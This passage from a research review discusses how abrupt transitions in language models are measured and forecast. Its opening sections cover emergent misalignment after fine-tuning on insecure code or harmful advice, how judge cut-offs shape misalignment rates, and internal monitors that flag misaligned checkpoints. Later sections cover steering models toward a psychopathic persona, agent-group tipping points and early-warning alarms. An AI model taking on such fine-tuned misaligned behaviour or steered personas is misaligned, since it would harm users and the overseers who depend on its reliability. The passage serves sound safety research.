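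### Judges, cut-offs and denominators

The misalignment rate also depends on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position* (not the 2024 paper with the same short title), re-scored identical answers with different judges and boundary rules and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. One of the choices was whether an answer that scores exactly 30 counts as misaligned. This matters because Nadaf found that a judge model used only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. If the typical score drifts down past that number during training, the rate can jump even though the answers get worse gradually.

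Coherence cut-offs differ too. Rao and colleagues used 50, while *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used 30 and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 70. A harmful but rambling answer that scores 60 for coherence counts in the first two studies but not in the third.

The choice of denominator can matter as much. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers were misaligned. That is 5.9 per cent of the coherent answers, but 4.5 per cent of all 1,200 answers. If a model becomes less coherent during training, the rate among coherent answers can rise even if the number of misaligned answers does not.

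The choice of cut-off affects the size of a rate more than the direction of a change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recalculated the rates for 75 training runs at five alignment cut-offs from 20 to 40. At every cut-off, more than 96 per cent of the runs changed in the same direction. A different cut-off is therefore fairly unlikely to overturn a claim that misalignment rose, but it could overturn a claim that misalignment rose by at least 30 points.

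The choice of axis and the spacing of measurements affect how sudden a change looks. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted misalignment against training loss instead of training steps. In most cases it rose along a roughly logarithmic curve as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, scored a 7-billion-parameter model every two steps as it trained on flawed medical answers. Malicious behaviour began to appear at steps 14 to 16, and by step 20 its score had reached 31 or 47 out of 100, depending on how flawed the data were. If the same runs were scored every 25 steps, the whole rise would appear as one jump.

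### Other replications from 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest test of the insecure-code result. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse. GPT-4o met this criterion. Two of the open models met it with both of the seeds tried and three more only with the second, so a researcher who used one seed would have reported the effect in either two or five of the 12, depending on the seed. Training on bad medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 open models, but the test questions cover human safety, which overlaps with the subject of that advice.

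Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. As controls for 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost no misalignment. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. They also flagged any model whose general ability fell by more than five points, because a damaged model can give bad answers without being misaligned. They flagged two of the eight, including the one with the most misalignment.

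Domingues and colleagues also found that the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions, yet separate tests showed that they had become more discriminatory. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed substantially in at least one type of behaviour. A transition in the overall rate might therefore correspond to changes in different behaviours in different models. The researchers used only one seed for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

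The training method and the model also matter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that insecure code made 3.4 per cent of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned when they trained an adapter, but only 0.3 per cent when they trained all the parameters. Nadaf used the same base model as Rao and colleagues and could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and code framed as teaching material, as the insecure versions gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. But in four much larger models, Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that insecure code disrupted the models' ability to play consistent characters far more than secure code did.

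These studies support the existence of emergent misalignment but not a single, universal transition. Training on harmful advice produces misalignment in many models, while the effect of training on insecure code varies with the model, the seed and the training method. Rao and colleagues tested one base model, mostly on one dataset, and report no repeated seeds. They acknowledge that their failed markers don't show the behaviour is unreal. In the same base model, Nadaf reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero by removing a small set of internal directions throughout training, while removing random directions made no difference. The behaviour can therefore have an internal basis that the gradient norm and the turning vector don't track.

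### Criteria that would have separated the explanations

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a marker more strictly in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Their marker tracks a model's movement along seven internal directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They calibrated it on four datasets, defined a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and then tested the marker on three new datasets with four models and three seeds. It missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and gave five false alarms among the other 251. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the marker and the rate of misaligned answers crossed their thresholds at the same checkpoint.

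They also compared training on harmful answers with training on harmless answers to the same prompts. In two of the models, harmless training moved the internal state about two thirds to three quarters as far as harmful training did. A large internal movement is therefore poor evidence of misalignment by itself, and any marker needs a harmless run for comparison.

Rao and colleagues could have separated the main explanations for their results with four tests, as long as they had fixed the predictions beforehand:

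| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe content causes the recovery | Train on safe answers written to the same length as the risky ones | Misalignment falls as fast per token as it does with long safe answers |
| Answer length causes the recovery | Train on risky answers extended to the length of the long safe ones | Misalignment falls although the advice is still harmful |
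| Any unusual data cause the misalignment | Train on harmless but odd answers with the same number of tokens | The misalignment rate is close to that from risky advice |
| An internal transition accompanies the change in behaviour | Record the marker and the behaviour at the same checkpoints, in the same adapter, with several seeds | The marker peaks higher than in any harmless run, and the behaviour changes within a stated number of steps |

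The third test needs a margin, because harmless data can have some effect. Gupta and colleagues' two odd but harmless datasets gave rates of 4.5 and 5.9 per cent, so 5 per cent after risky advice would mean little, while 30 per cent would be hard to explain in this way. All four tests should use questions outside finance and a continuous measure alongside the judge's rate. Nadaf used the difference in log-probability between a misaligned answer and an aligned one of the same length. This measure avoids the judge's cut-offs, and matching the lengths keeps answer length from affecting the result.

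## Whether interventions move a transition as predicted

An internal marker can accompany a sudden change without causing it, because many things change together as a model trains. To test a suspected cause, a researcher has to alter it, hold everything else fixed and check whether the sudden change moves as predicted.

People tend to read a word more slowly when a language model assigns it a low probability. This match between models and readers improves early in training, then peaks and often gets worse, even as the model gets better at predicting text. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) starts from the observation that, in three of four collections of reading times, the peak came at about the time when induction heads and attention heads that link grammatically related words appeared.

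Aoyama and Wilcox first switched off one attention head at a time in trained models, to see whether removing the specialised heads improved the match with human readers. None of the 200 resulting correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also trained two-layer models with a penalty that kept the grammatical heads from forming. These models tended to match human readers better at the end of training than models without the penalty, though the penalty often slowed the decline in the match instead of stopping it. A penalty on induction heads had mixed effects. The results give some support to the idea that forming the heads changes what a model learns afterwards. But a penalty on attention can affect much else in training, so a stronger test would compare it with an equally large penalty on arbitrary attention patterns.

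### How to design an intervention

A single altered run shows little more than that the alteration had some effect. In a dose ladder, researchers apply the same intervention at several strengths and predict the order of the results. If the dose has no effect, four results fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and six results one time in 720. The ladder also shows whether behaviour changes gradually with the dose or all at once.

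In a reversal design, the researcher raises a setting step by step and then lowers it again in the same system. If the behaviour changes back at a different setting from the one where it first changed, it depends on the system's history as well as the current setting.

Both designs need matched controls, which share everything with the intervention except the supposed cause. For added training text, a control could be the same number of tokens on another subject. To check for collateral damage, researchers also need to list unrelated abilities in advance and treat the result as invalid if too many of them deteriorate.

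### Catastrophe flags

Decades ago, psychologists had a similar dispute over whether children's thinking develops in stages, as Jean Piaget held, or gradually. In one of Piaget's tests, an experimenter pours liquid from one glass into a glass of a different width and asks whether the amount has changed. Young children usually judge by the height of the liquid. *Stagewise cognitive development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) proposed a common set of criteria for deciding whether children move to the correct answer through a genuine discontinuity. The criteria, known as catastrophe flags, come from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems whose stable states can disappear after a tiny change in conditions.

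Their model, the cusp, has one behaviour X and two settings, a and b. The system settles where

X³ − aX − b = 0.

When a = 3 and b is between −2 and 2, this equation has three solutions, two stable and one unstable between them. Suppose b rises slowly from −3. The system stays in its lower state until b reaches 2, where that state disappears and X jumps from −1 to 2. If b then falls, the system stays in its upper state until b reaches −2, where X jumps from 1 to −2. When a is zero or negative, there is only one state for each b, and X changes without a jump.

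Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, describe eight flags. Four of them require an intervention.

| Flag | What the researcher looks for | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A switch from one state to another | Observation |
| Bimodality | Two clusters of scores | Observation |
| Inaccessibility | A gap between the clusters that no stable state fills | Observation |
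| Anomalous variance | Unusually variable behaviour near the change | Observation |
| Hysteresis | Jumps at different points on the way up and on the way down | Varying a setting in both directions |
| Divergence | Nearly identical starts that end in different states | Varying the settings along a planned path |
| Divergence of linear response | Large swings after a small disturbance | Disturbing the system |
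| Critical slowing down | Slow recovery after a small disturbance | Disturbing the system |

Van der Maas and Molenaar consider a jump and two clusters necessary but not sufficient, because a smooth acceleration can look the same. They regard hysteresis and divergence as unique to catastrophe models. They also treat anomalous variance as strong evidence, but the variance of a success rate is largest at 50 per cent, so it peaks in the middle of any smooth S-curve. They met this problem with their own right-or-wrong questions and looked for unusual answering strategies instead.

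Van der Maas and Molenaar tested 101 children 11 times over seven months, and 24 of the children improved sharply between two neighbouring sessions. They also looked for hysteresis, but called the results inconclusive. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into sausages of 10, 20, 40 and 80 centimetres, then shortened it through the same lengths, asking each time whether the weight had changed. One child changed answer between 20 and 40 centimetres as the clay was lengthened but between 20 and 10 as it was shortened, as hysteresis predicts. When the same child repeated the test, the two points were reversed. Of the 65 children who took this test, 43 answered correctly throughout and so could not show the effect.

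Psychologists have also applied criteria from catastrophe theory to neural networks. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, tested a small network that learned to solve balance-scale problems and found no evidence of stage transitions. This result is weak evidence about modern language models, but it shows that a network can fail the criteria.

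### Hysteresis and separate runs

Hysteresis means that the state of a single system depends on its history. In the cusp model with a = 3, X can be about −1.7 or about 1.7 when b is zero, depending on whether b last came from below or from above. To test a language model for hysteresis during training, a researcher could increase the share of harmful examples in stages, then reduce it through the same stages and compare the model's behaviour at each share. Rao and colleagues did a simple version of this test with cycles of risky and safe answers.

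Testing for hysteresis requires raising a variable and then lowering it again on the same model. Two separate training runs that end differently do not include this reversal, so they are not evidence of hysteresis. If one model trains on text that supports a rule and another on text that contradicts it, the data alone may explain the difference between them.

A slow response can also look like hysteresis. If behaviour always lags 50 steps behind the setting, it will change late in both directions even though there is only one stable state. Doubling the length of each stage would roughly halve the gap between the two points where behaviour changes, whereas true hysteresis would leave a gap however slow the sweep. Steering can't produce hysteresis across fresh prompts, because it leaves the parameters unchanged and each prompt starts from the same model. It could within one long conversation,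 where earlier answers remain in the prompt.

### A rule learned and lost in one run

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, combined dose ladders with registered predictions. They trained a transformer with 11.5 million parameters on ordinary web text and tested whether it chose "she" after a girl's name. In a typical test, "Sue cried because", the rule calls for "she", but "he" is the most common pronoun in the training text. In the control condition, "Tom cried because", the rule also calls for "he".

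In one run, the model chose correctly on 94 per cent of the unseen "she" tests by step 925. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero, although the training data had not changed and still contained examples of the rule. It continued to solve the control tests, and the training loss showed no sign of the change. A developer who tested the model only early in training would have missed that it later lost the ability.

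Li and Sreedhar fixed a classifier in advance to decide what counted as losing a rule. It averages accuracy over three neighbouring checkpoints and takes the mean of the last tenth of the tests as the final score. It then applies these rules in order:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unstable | Accuracy varies by at least 20 points during the last tenth of the tests |
| Recovered | The final score is at least 80 per cent |
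| Displaced | Accuracy reached 80 per cent at some point, but the final score is at most 60 |
| Partial | Accuracy reached 80 per cent, and the final score is between 60 and 80 |
| Never | Accuracy never reached 80 per cent |

A label counts only if the control condition ends at 80 per cent or above and has fallen by less than 15 points from its peak. This excludes models that can no longer handle such sentences. The name "recovered" is slightly misleading because it also covers runs in which the rule never weakened.

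Li and Sreedhar also predicted that a continuous measure, the average log-probability of "she" minus that of "he" after feminine cues, would cross zero as the behaviour collapsed. In the two web runs where the measure passed its validity gate, it crossed at steps 2,800 and 2,900, while the collapse began at steps 2,800 and 3,000. The model gets a test right exactly when "she" is more probable than "he", so the average difference should cross zero at about the time accuracy falls below 50 per cent. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem, and mainly shows that the result holds for a second set of prompts.

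The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and in none of the runs on web text. Li and Sreedhar attribute the difference to how often each collection supports the rule. But the collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers edited the text directly.

### Two dose ladders

For the first ladder, Li and Sreedhar took TinyStories and changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in 43.7, 64.5 or 100 per cent of the places that supported the rule, keeping the number of tokens the same. The average log-probability difference fell from 3.68 in the original text to 0.27, −0.38 and −2.99 at these three doses. None of the three runs at the lowest dose counted as displaced, while all three did at the highest.

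The middle dose failed the gate for collateral damage because, in two of its three runs, the model also lost the rule for choosing between "a" and "an". Li and Sreedhar therefore voided that dose's verdicts. The highest dose passed the same gate, so the damage may be due more to chance differences between runs than to the strength of the edit. The remaining three points are still in the predicted order, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

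The second series of doses is more convincing because it is longer and every dose passed. Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel. The original stories contained 485,862 correct uses and 20,731 incorrect ones. Changing half of the correct uses leaves 242,931 correct and 263,662 incorrect, a ratio of 0.92.

| Share of "an" changed (%) | Correct uses per incorrect use | Final accuracy in three runs | Mean |
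|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.76, 0.69, 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 66.7 | 0.47 | 0.66, 0.37, 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 75 | 0.32 | 0.28, 0.13, 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.25, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mean fell at every step, as predicted, while scores on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within five points of the original. This is strong evidence that the edited text caused the loss, at least in a model of this size. Two other predictions about this ladder failed. Li and Sreedhar expected the rule to survive when half the uses were changed, but no run reached 80 per cent. They also expected the control tests to fail at the highest dose, but these stayed at 94 per cent or above in every run.

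The classifier labelled 10 of the 12 runs at the four middle doses unstable, meaning their accuracy was still changing when training stopped. Longer training might have shifted these intermediate values and changed the pattern across doses.

The example also shows that a change can be abrupt over training time but gradual across doses. When two thirds of the uses were changed, the rule emerged and then collapsed within the run. Yet final accuracy declined gradually as the dose increased, and no drop between neighbouring doses reached 30 points, even though the first gap covered half the dose range. The curve over time follows one model at one dose, while the curve over doses compares the end points of different models. Anyone claiming a sudden change therefore has to specify the variable, such as training time or dose, over which it is sudden.

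### The failed restoration

Li and Sreedhar then tried to recover the pronoun rule in the web text. They added documents in which girls' names led to "she" and boys' names to "he", and removed the same number of tokens of neutral text. The doses were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3 times the density of support for the rule in TinyStories. No run at any dose recovered the rule. The average log-probability difference was −0.52 without the additions, rose to 0.16 at a dose of 1, and fell to −0.28 at a dose of 3.

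About a third of the added text came after the point where the rule usually collapsed. In a registered follow-up, Li and Sreedhar put all of the third dose either before or after that point, with three runs for each timing. Again, none of the runs recovered. One run with the early dose reached 100 per cent accuracy while text was being added, then lost the rule when the additions ended.

Li and Sreedhar conclude that the same edit can destroy a rule but not restore it. The failure to restore it is well documented, but the two edits differed in more than direction. The removal changed sentences about the names used in the tests, while the restoration added sentences about other names, so that success would require a general rule and not memorised sentences. This precaution is sensible, but it makes restoration harder. The different names may not explain the whole failure, because the run that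 briefly reached 100 per cent shows that learning could carry over between names.

The experiment also doesn't show hysteresis, because every run started from scratch and the removal and restoration used different collections of text. A reversal test could take one model trained on TinyStories, continue its training on the edited stories until it lost the rule, and then return it to the original stories. The test would give evidence of hysteresis if the rule came back only at a much higher level of support than the level at which it had disappeared, and if slower sweeps didn't close the gap.

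### The scoreboard

Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions in their own version-control repository and published the result of each.

| Subject | Passed | Failed | Could not be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Survival of rules in the two collections | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Location of the critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 |
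| Removing support for the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Removing support for "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Restoring the pronoun rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The overall pass rate means little, because some predictions were much easier than others. Two of the passes, for example, were predictions that a very small dose and a late dose would fail to restore the rule. It is more informative that predictions about the direction of a change mostly succeeded, while those about where a boundary lies mostly failed. The gates left eight predictions unscored. Without the gates, Li and Sreedhar could have counted the voided middle dose as a success, since all three of its runs had lost the rule.

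The pronoun rule also emerged early in public models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then weakened in the smaller ones. This suggests the pattern isn't peculiar to one tiny model. But nobody has repeated the edits at that scale, so the causal evidence still comes from models with 11.5 million parameters.

### Examples and steering combined

Researchers can also vary a dose after a model has been trained. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied two doses at once in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One was the number of examples in the prompt, from 0 to 128, in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopath or another unusual character would. The other was the strength of a steering vector that pushed the model towards or away from the same character.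 They recorded the probability that the model's own answer matched the character.

Their theory treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer in character or as usual. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If steering changes the earlier odds and the examples act as evidence, the two doses add up:

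log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and γ set the strength of each effect, while α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The probability of an answer in character is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Under this formula, steadily strengthening an intervention can produce what looks like a jump. Suppose, with invented constants, that the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N and the prompt contains 16 examples.

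| Steering strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability (%) | 0.2 | 2 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds. The first step raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while the third and fourth raise it by 38 each. Yet the curve is continuous everywhere. Its slope is a·P(1 − P), which is at most a/4. Since a is 2 here, steps of 0.1 instead of 1 would each raise the probability by at most 5 percentage points.

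The two kinds of answer are equally likely when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which the model switches:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented constants, the switch comes at 36 examples without steering, 16 with a steering strength of 1, and 64 with a strength of −1. The formula predicts how far one intervention should shift the effect of the other. Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting line a phase boundary, though physicists would strictly call it a crossover.

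They fitted the four constants to some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. Across five characters, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and observed switching points at 0.97. For two other models of similar size, the switching-point correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation for probabilities was again 0.98.

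These are impressive results for a formula with four constants, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. If every predicted switching point were twice the true value, the correlation would still be 1. The held-out steering strengths also came from the same range as the fitted ones, so this was mostly a test of interpolation. Predicting the boundary for a new model or character would require fitting the constants to new measurements.

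The formula works only for moderate steering. The useful range was −3 to 3 for the three darkest characters and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the probability drifted towards 50 per cent, even with many examples in the prompt. This could mislead a researcher who looks only for the point where the probability is 50 per cent. "Yes" was in character for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a broken model that always answered "yes" would also score 50 per cent. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent the character differently, or that their method failed to find a suitable steering vector.

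### Tipping points in groups of agents

Bigelow and colleagues predicted a model's behaviour from other measurements of the same model. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, attempted the harder task of predicting a group's behaviour from tests of single agents. In each group, 32 agents running on a language model judged whether a claim about the climate was true, exchanged messages and judged it again, for eight rounds. The tipping point is the share of agents that must start with the correct answer for the group to agree on it by the end.

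Plotting how discussions ended against how they began can appear to show a tipping point even when discussion has no effect. Suppose that 90 per cent of agents start with the right answer to an easy question and 20 per cent to a hard one, and that nobody changes their mind. The plot would appear to show a tipping point somewhere between 20 and 90 per cent. Fukushima found this problem in a public dataset of 6,400 discussions. Depending on the model, 50 to 99.5 per cent of the variance in starting opinions lay between questions. Among discussions of the same question, the correlation between the starting share and the outcome was only 0.04 to 0.27.

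Fukushima therefore assigned the starting opinions at random. A second setting, α (unrelated to Bigelow and colleagues' α), controlled how many messages an agent read. After accepting r messages, an agent accepted the next with probability e^(−αr), so agents read fewer messages when α was larger.

To predict the outcome, Fukushima put 31,824 separate questions to single agents running on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each agent's log-odds of answering correctly were roughly a starting value, called the field, plus a contribution from every message it read. Each message contributed less when the agent read more of them. From these measurements, Fukushima calculated how the share of correct agents should change from one round to the next. A tipping point is a share that would stay the same if undisturbed but from which any small deviation grows. According to the calculation, having agents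 read fewer messages should lower the tipping point until it meets the state of wrong consensus and both disappear, as a stable state does in the cusp model.

The registered prediction was that the transition would occur at α = 0.435 ± 0.03, where agents read about 6.4 of the 31 possible messages. The test was whether, beyond that point, groups that started with at most a quarter of their agents correct would reach a wrong consensus less than 20 per cent of the time.

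The prediction failed clearly. In 1,414 discussions, the rate of wrong consensus from those starts fell from 98 per cent at α = 0.20 to 75 per cent at α = 1.00, and never came near 20 per cent. Even when three quarters of the agents started with the right answer, the group reached a correct consensus only 28 to 45 per cent of the time.

Fukushima traced the failure mainly to the field, which averaged 0.94 for the claims used to measure the agents but was only 0.16 to 0.55 for the four claims in the group experiment. An agent that had read no messages would answer correctly about 72 per cent of the time on the measurement claims, but only 54 to 63 per cent of the time on the group claims. Using each claim's own field with the same message weights reproduced the group results fairly well. The explanation is plausible, but Fukushima did this calculation after the prediction had failed.

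The registered criterion had a separate flaw. The calculated value of 0.435 applies to discussions of unlimited length, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds with the original measurements, the rate of wrong consensus was still 67 per cent at α = 0.45 and fell below 20 per cent only at α = 0.63. The experiment would therefore have missed the predicted value even if the theory and the field had both been right. Running this simulation before registration would have exposed the problem. The flaw doesn't explain the whole failure, however, because at α = 1.00 the simulation gave a wrong consensus in 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent in the experiment.

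A second registered experiment was more successful. Fukushima tested whether the groups favoured false content, followed the model's prior beliefs or tended to affirm any claim. The experiment reversed the wording of four claims, which should reverse the outcome only under the last explanation. With the original wording, where the correct answer was to deny the claim, the average final share of correct agents was between 0 and 43 per cent. With the reversed wording, it was 98 to 100 per cent. Since the subject matter stayed almost the same, this is good evidence that the wording caused the difference in this model.

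Later predictions for another model, Qwen3 8B, also matched well. Across eight new claims and two reading levels, the calculation correctly classified 15 of 16 cases as having a tipping point or not. In the 11 cases where one appeared, the predicted share differed from the observed one by an average of 4 percentage points. Fukushima had registered the rule for choosing these eight claims but not the predicted values. This is a fair test on separate data, because the single-agent data came first and no group result entered the fit. But Fukushima computed the published values with a final version of the method after the groups had run, so choices made in that version could have improved the match.

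These successes also concern a different prediction, about where the tipping point lies when the amount agents read is held fixed. The registered prediction that failed was that the tipping point and the wrong consensus would both disappear once agents read few enough messages. No experiment has yet shown this.

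## Whether the onset of a transition can be predicted

Fukushima's prediction about groups of agents could fail clearly because it gave a value and a test before the discussions ran. Predicting when a sudden change will happen in training, or at what model size, is the hardest test of a criterion for the same reason. A forecaster has to define the event before it happens, and so can't adjust the definition to fit the finished curve, as a researcher labelling it afterwards can. This rules out some natural definitions, such as the point where a score reaches half of its eventual maximum, which nobody can identify during a run because the maximum could still rise.

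### What a forecast has to report

Suppose a program monitors a training run and can raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs (those in which the ability never appears) that set off the alarm. If the program also predicts a range of steps for the event, its coverage is the share of runs in which the event falls within that range.

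Many researchers instead report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the runs with earlier alarms always have earlier events. The invented alarms below show why this isn't enough.

| Alarm | Run with event at step 6,000 | Run with event at step 6,500 | Run with event at step 7,000 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,950 | 6,450 | 6,950 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| C | 5,000 | 5,500 | 6,000 | 1 |

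Alarm A ranks the runs perfectly but gives only 50 steps of warning, because it detects a change already under way. Alarm B gives thousands of steps of warning and never misses an event, but it would also go off in every negative run. Only alarm C is useful, and only if it does not go off in negative runs.

Lowering an alarm's threshold usually gives earlier warnings and more false alarms, so a fair comparison of warning methods holds the false-alarm rate constant. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) compares methods at a false-alarm rate of 3 to 7 per cent, a range fixed in advance.

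### Forecasts for individual training runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe applied these standards to the copying of repeated sequences. Copying depends on induction heads, which in turn depend on a simpler component, a previous-token head. This head attends to the token just before the current one. Howe tested whether its formation could predict when copying would appear.

The experiment used 45 small transformers and an artificial language. Thirty of the networks had two layers and trained on text with repeated sequences, with identical settings and different seeds. The other 15 were negative runs. Ten of these trained on text without repetition, where copying would not have improved their predictions, and five had only one layer, so they could not form induction heads. The event to be predicted occurred when repetition improved a network's predictions by at least 2 nats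 at two consecutive checks. The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10.

Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A forecast based only on the training settings would have predicted the same step for all 30 networks. The precursor's timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event's, and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time to the event. An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold in hindsight to get the best performance. In at least one run, the loss alarm went off after the event. The precursor alarm stayed silent in all 15 negative runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18 per cent.

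To produce a range, Howe used 15 of the 30 networks to measure how far the event fell from the point 975 steps after the alarm. The resulting ranges, typically 300 steps wide, contained the event in all 15 of the other networks. If events were spread evenly between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a fixed 300-step range chosen without any alarm would contain about one in six events.

Howe then froze the rule and scored it once on each of two new sets of networks. Howe forecast that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. All ten events fell in that range in the test with a wider network and less repetition in the text, as did nine of ten in the test with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three negative runs.

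In a further experiment, the gap between alarm and event fell outside the fixed range. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. But the alarm still came about 84 per cent of the way to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed range with a ratio, forecasting that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the alarm.

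This rule passed a third blind test, at a new learning rate, on all five events, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the range runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That is more than four times as wide as before and covers most of the period in which the original 30 networks learned to copy. The observed ratios ran from 1.16 to 1.23, so a narrower range might also have passed.

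### Where the forecasts failed

The original negative runs were an easy test for the alarm. In the first artificial language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. Howe therefore designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which such a head also helped with ordinary prediction. Induction could not form in any of the ten runs on this language, but the alarm went off in all of them, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had registered a prediction that the alarm would fail in this way.

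The remedy was to require both the precursor and a slight early improvement in copying at the same check. This combined alarm did not go off in the ten blocked runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In the ten trap-language runs that learned to copy, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Even so, no false alarms in ten runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26 per cent. Many components of a large model trained on ordinary text probably serve several purposes, so the trap language may be a better guide to real conditions than the first language was.

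The half-of-maximum rule used to define the event also failed. Outliers broke it first in Howe's grokking experiments and then in the public Pythia models, and Howe switched to absolute thresholds only after the second failure.

Alarms fitted to one kind of training often failed on another. Howe analysed 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, and thresholds fitted to either task did not work on the other. For the digits, the best forecaster with few false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. Its performance collapsed when Howe controlled the overall size of the network's parameters, because it had relied on that size to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe still gave warnings of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms.

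Another probe initially looked like the best alarm in the project, with 34,200 steps of warning. In a registered follow-up, it went off in new negative runs, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the experimental intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

The successful forecasts cover one ability with a known precursor, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. The registration dates come from Howe's own public repository, not an outside registry. In three families of public models, the precursor appeared before copying, but the Pythia models all learned to copy by the same saved checkpoint, so they can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A developer with one large run can't measure coverage or false alarms at that size, though Howe suggests deliberately training models that cannot acquire the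 ability.

### Long warnings with little information

Other proposed alarms for grokking give longer warnings but less information about when it will happen. One, from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), measures how much the order of training steps affects a network's parameters. The network is trained on one batch of examples and then another, then trained again from the same starting point with the batches in the opposite order, and the resulting parameters are compared. The alarm goes off when the difference, scaled by the size of the steps, exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor of 20.

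In three runs on a bracket-counting task with identical settings, the alarm went off at step 200 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The lead time between alarm and grokking was more than 90 per cent of the grokking step in each run, but the alarm didn't indicate which network would grok first. Xu also fitted the lead time as a power of the grokking step, with an R² of 0.99 on another task. This formula can't forecast grokking, because it needs the grokking step as an input. The close fit is also nearly automatic, since the lead time almost equals the grokking step whenever the alarm comes very early.

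False alarms are also possible. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, the measure grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never grokked. That growth satisfies the tenfold condition, so only the fixed floor could prevent a false alarm.

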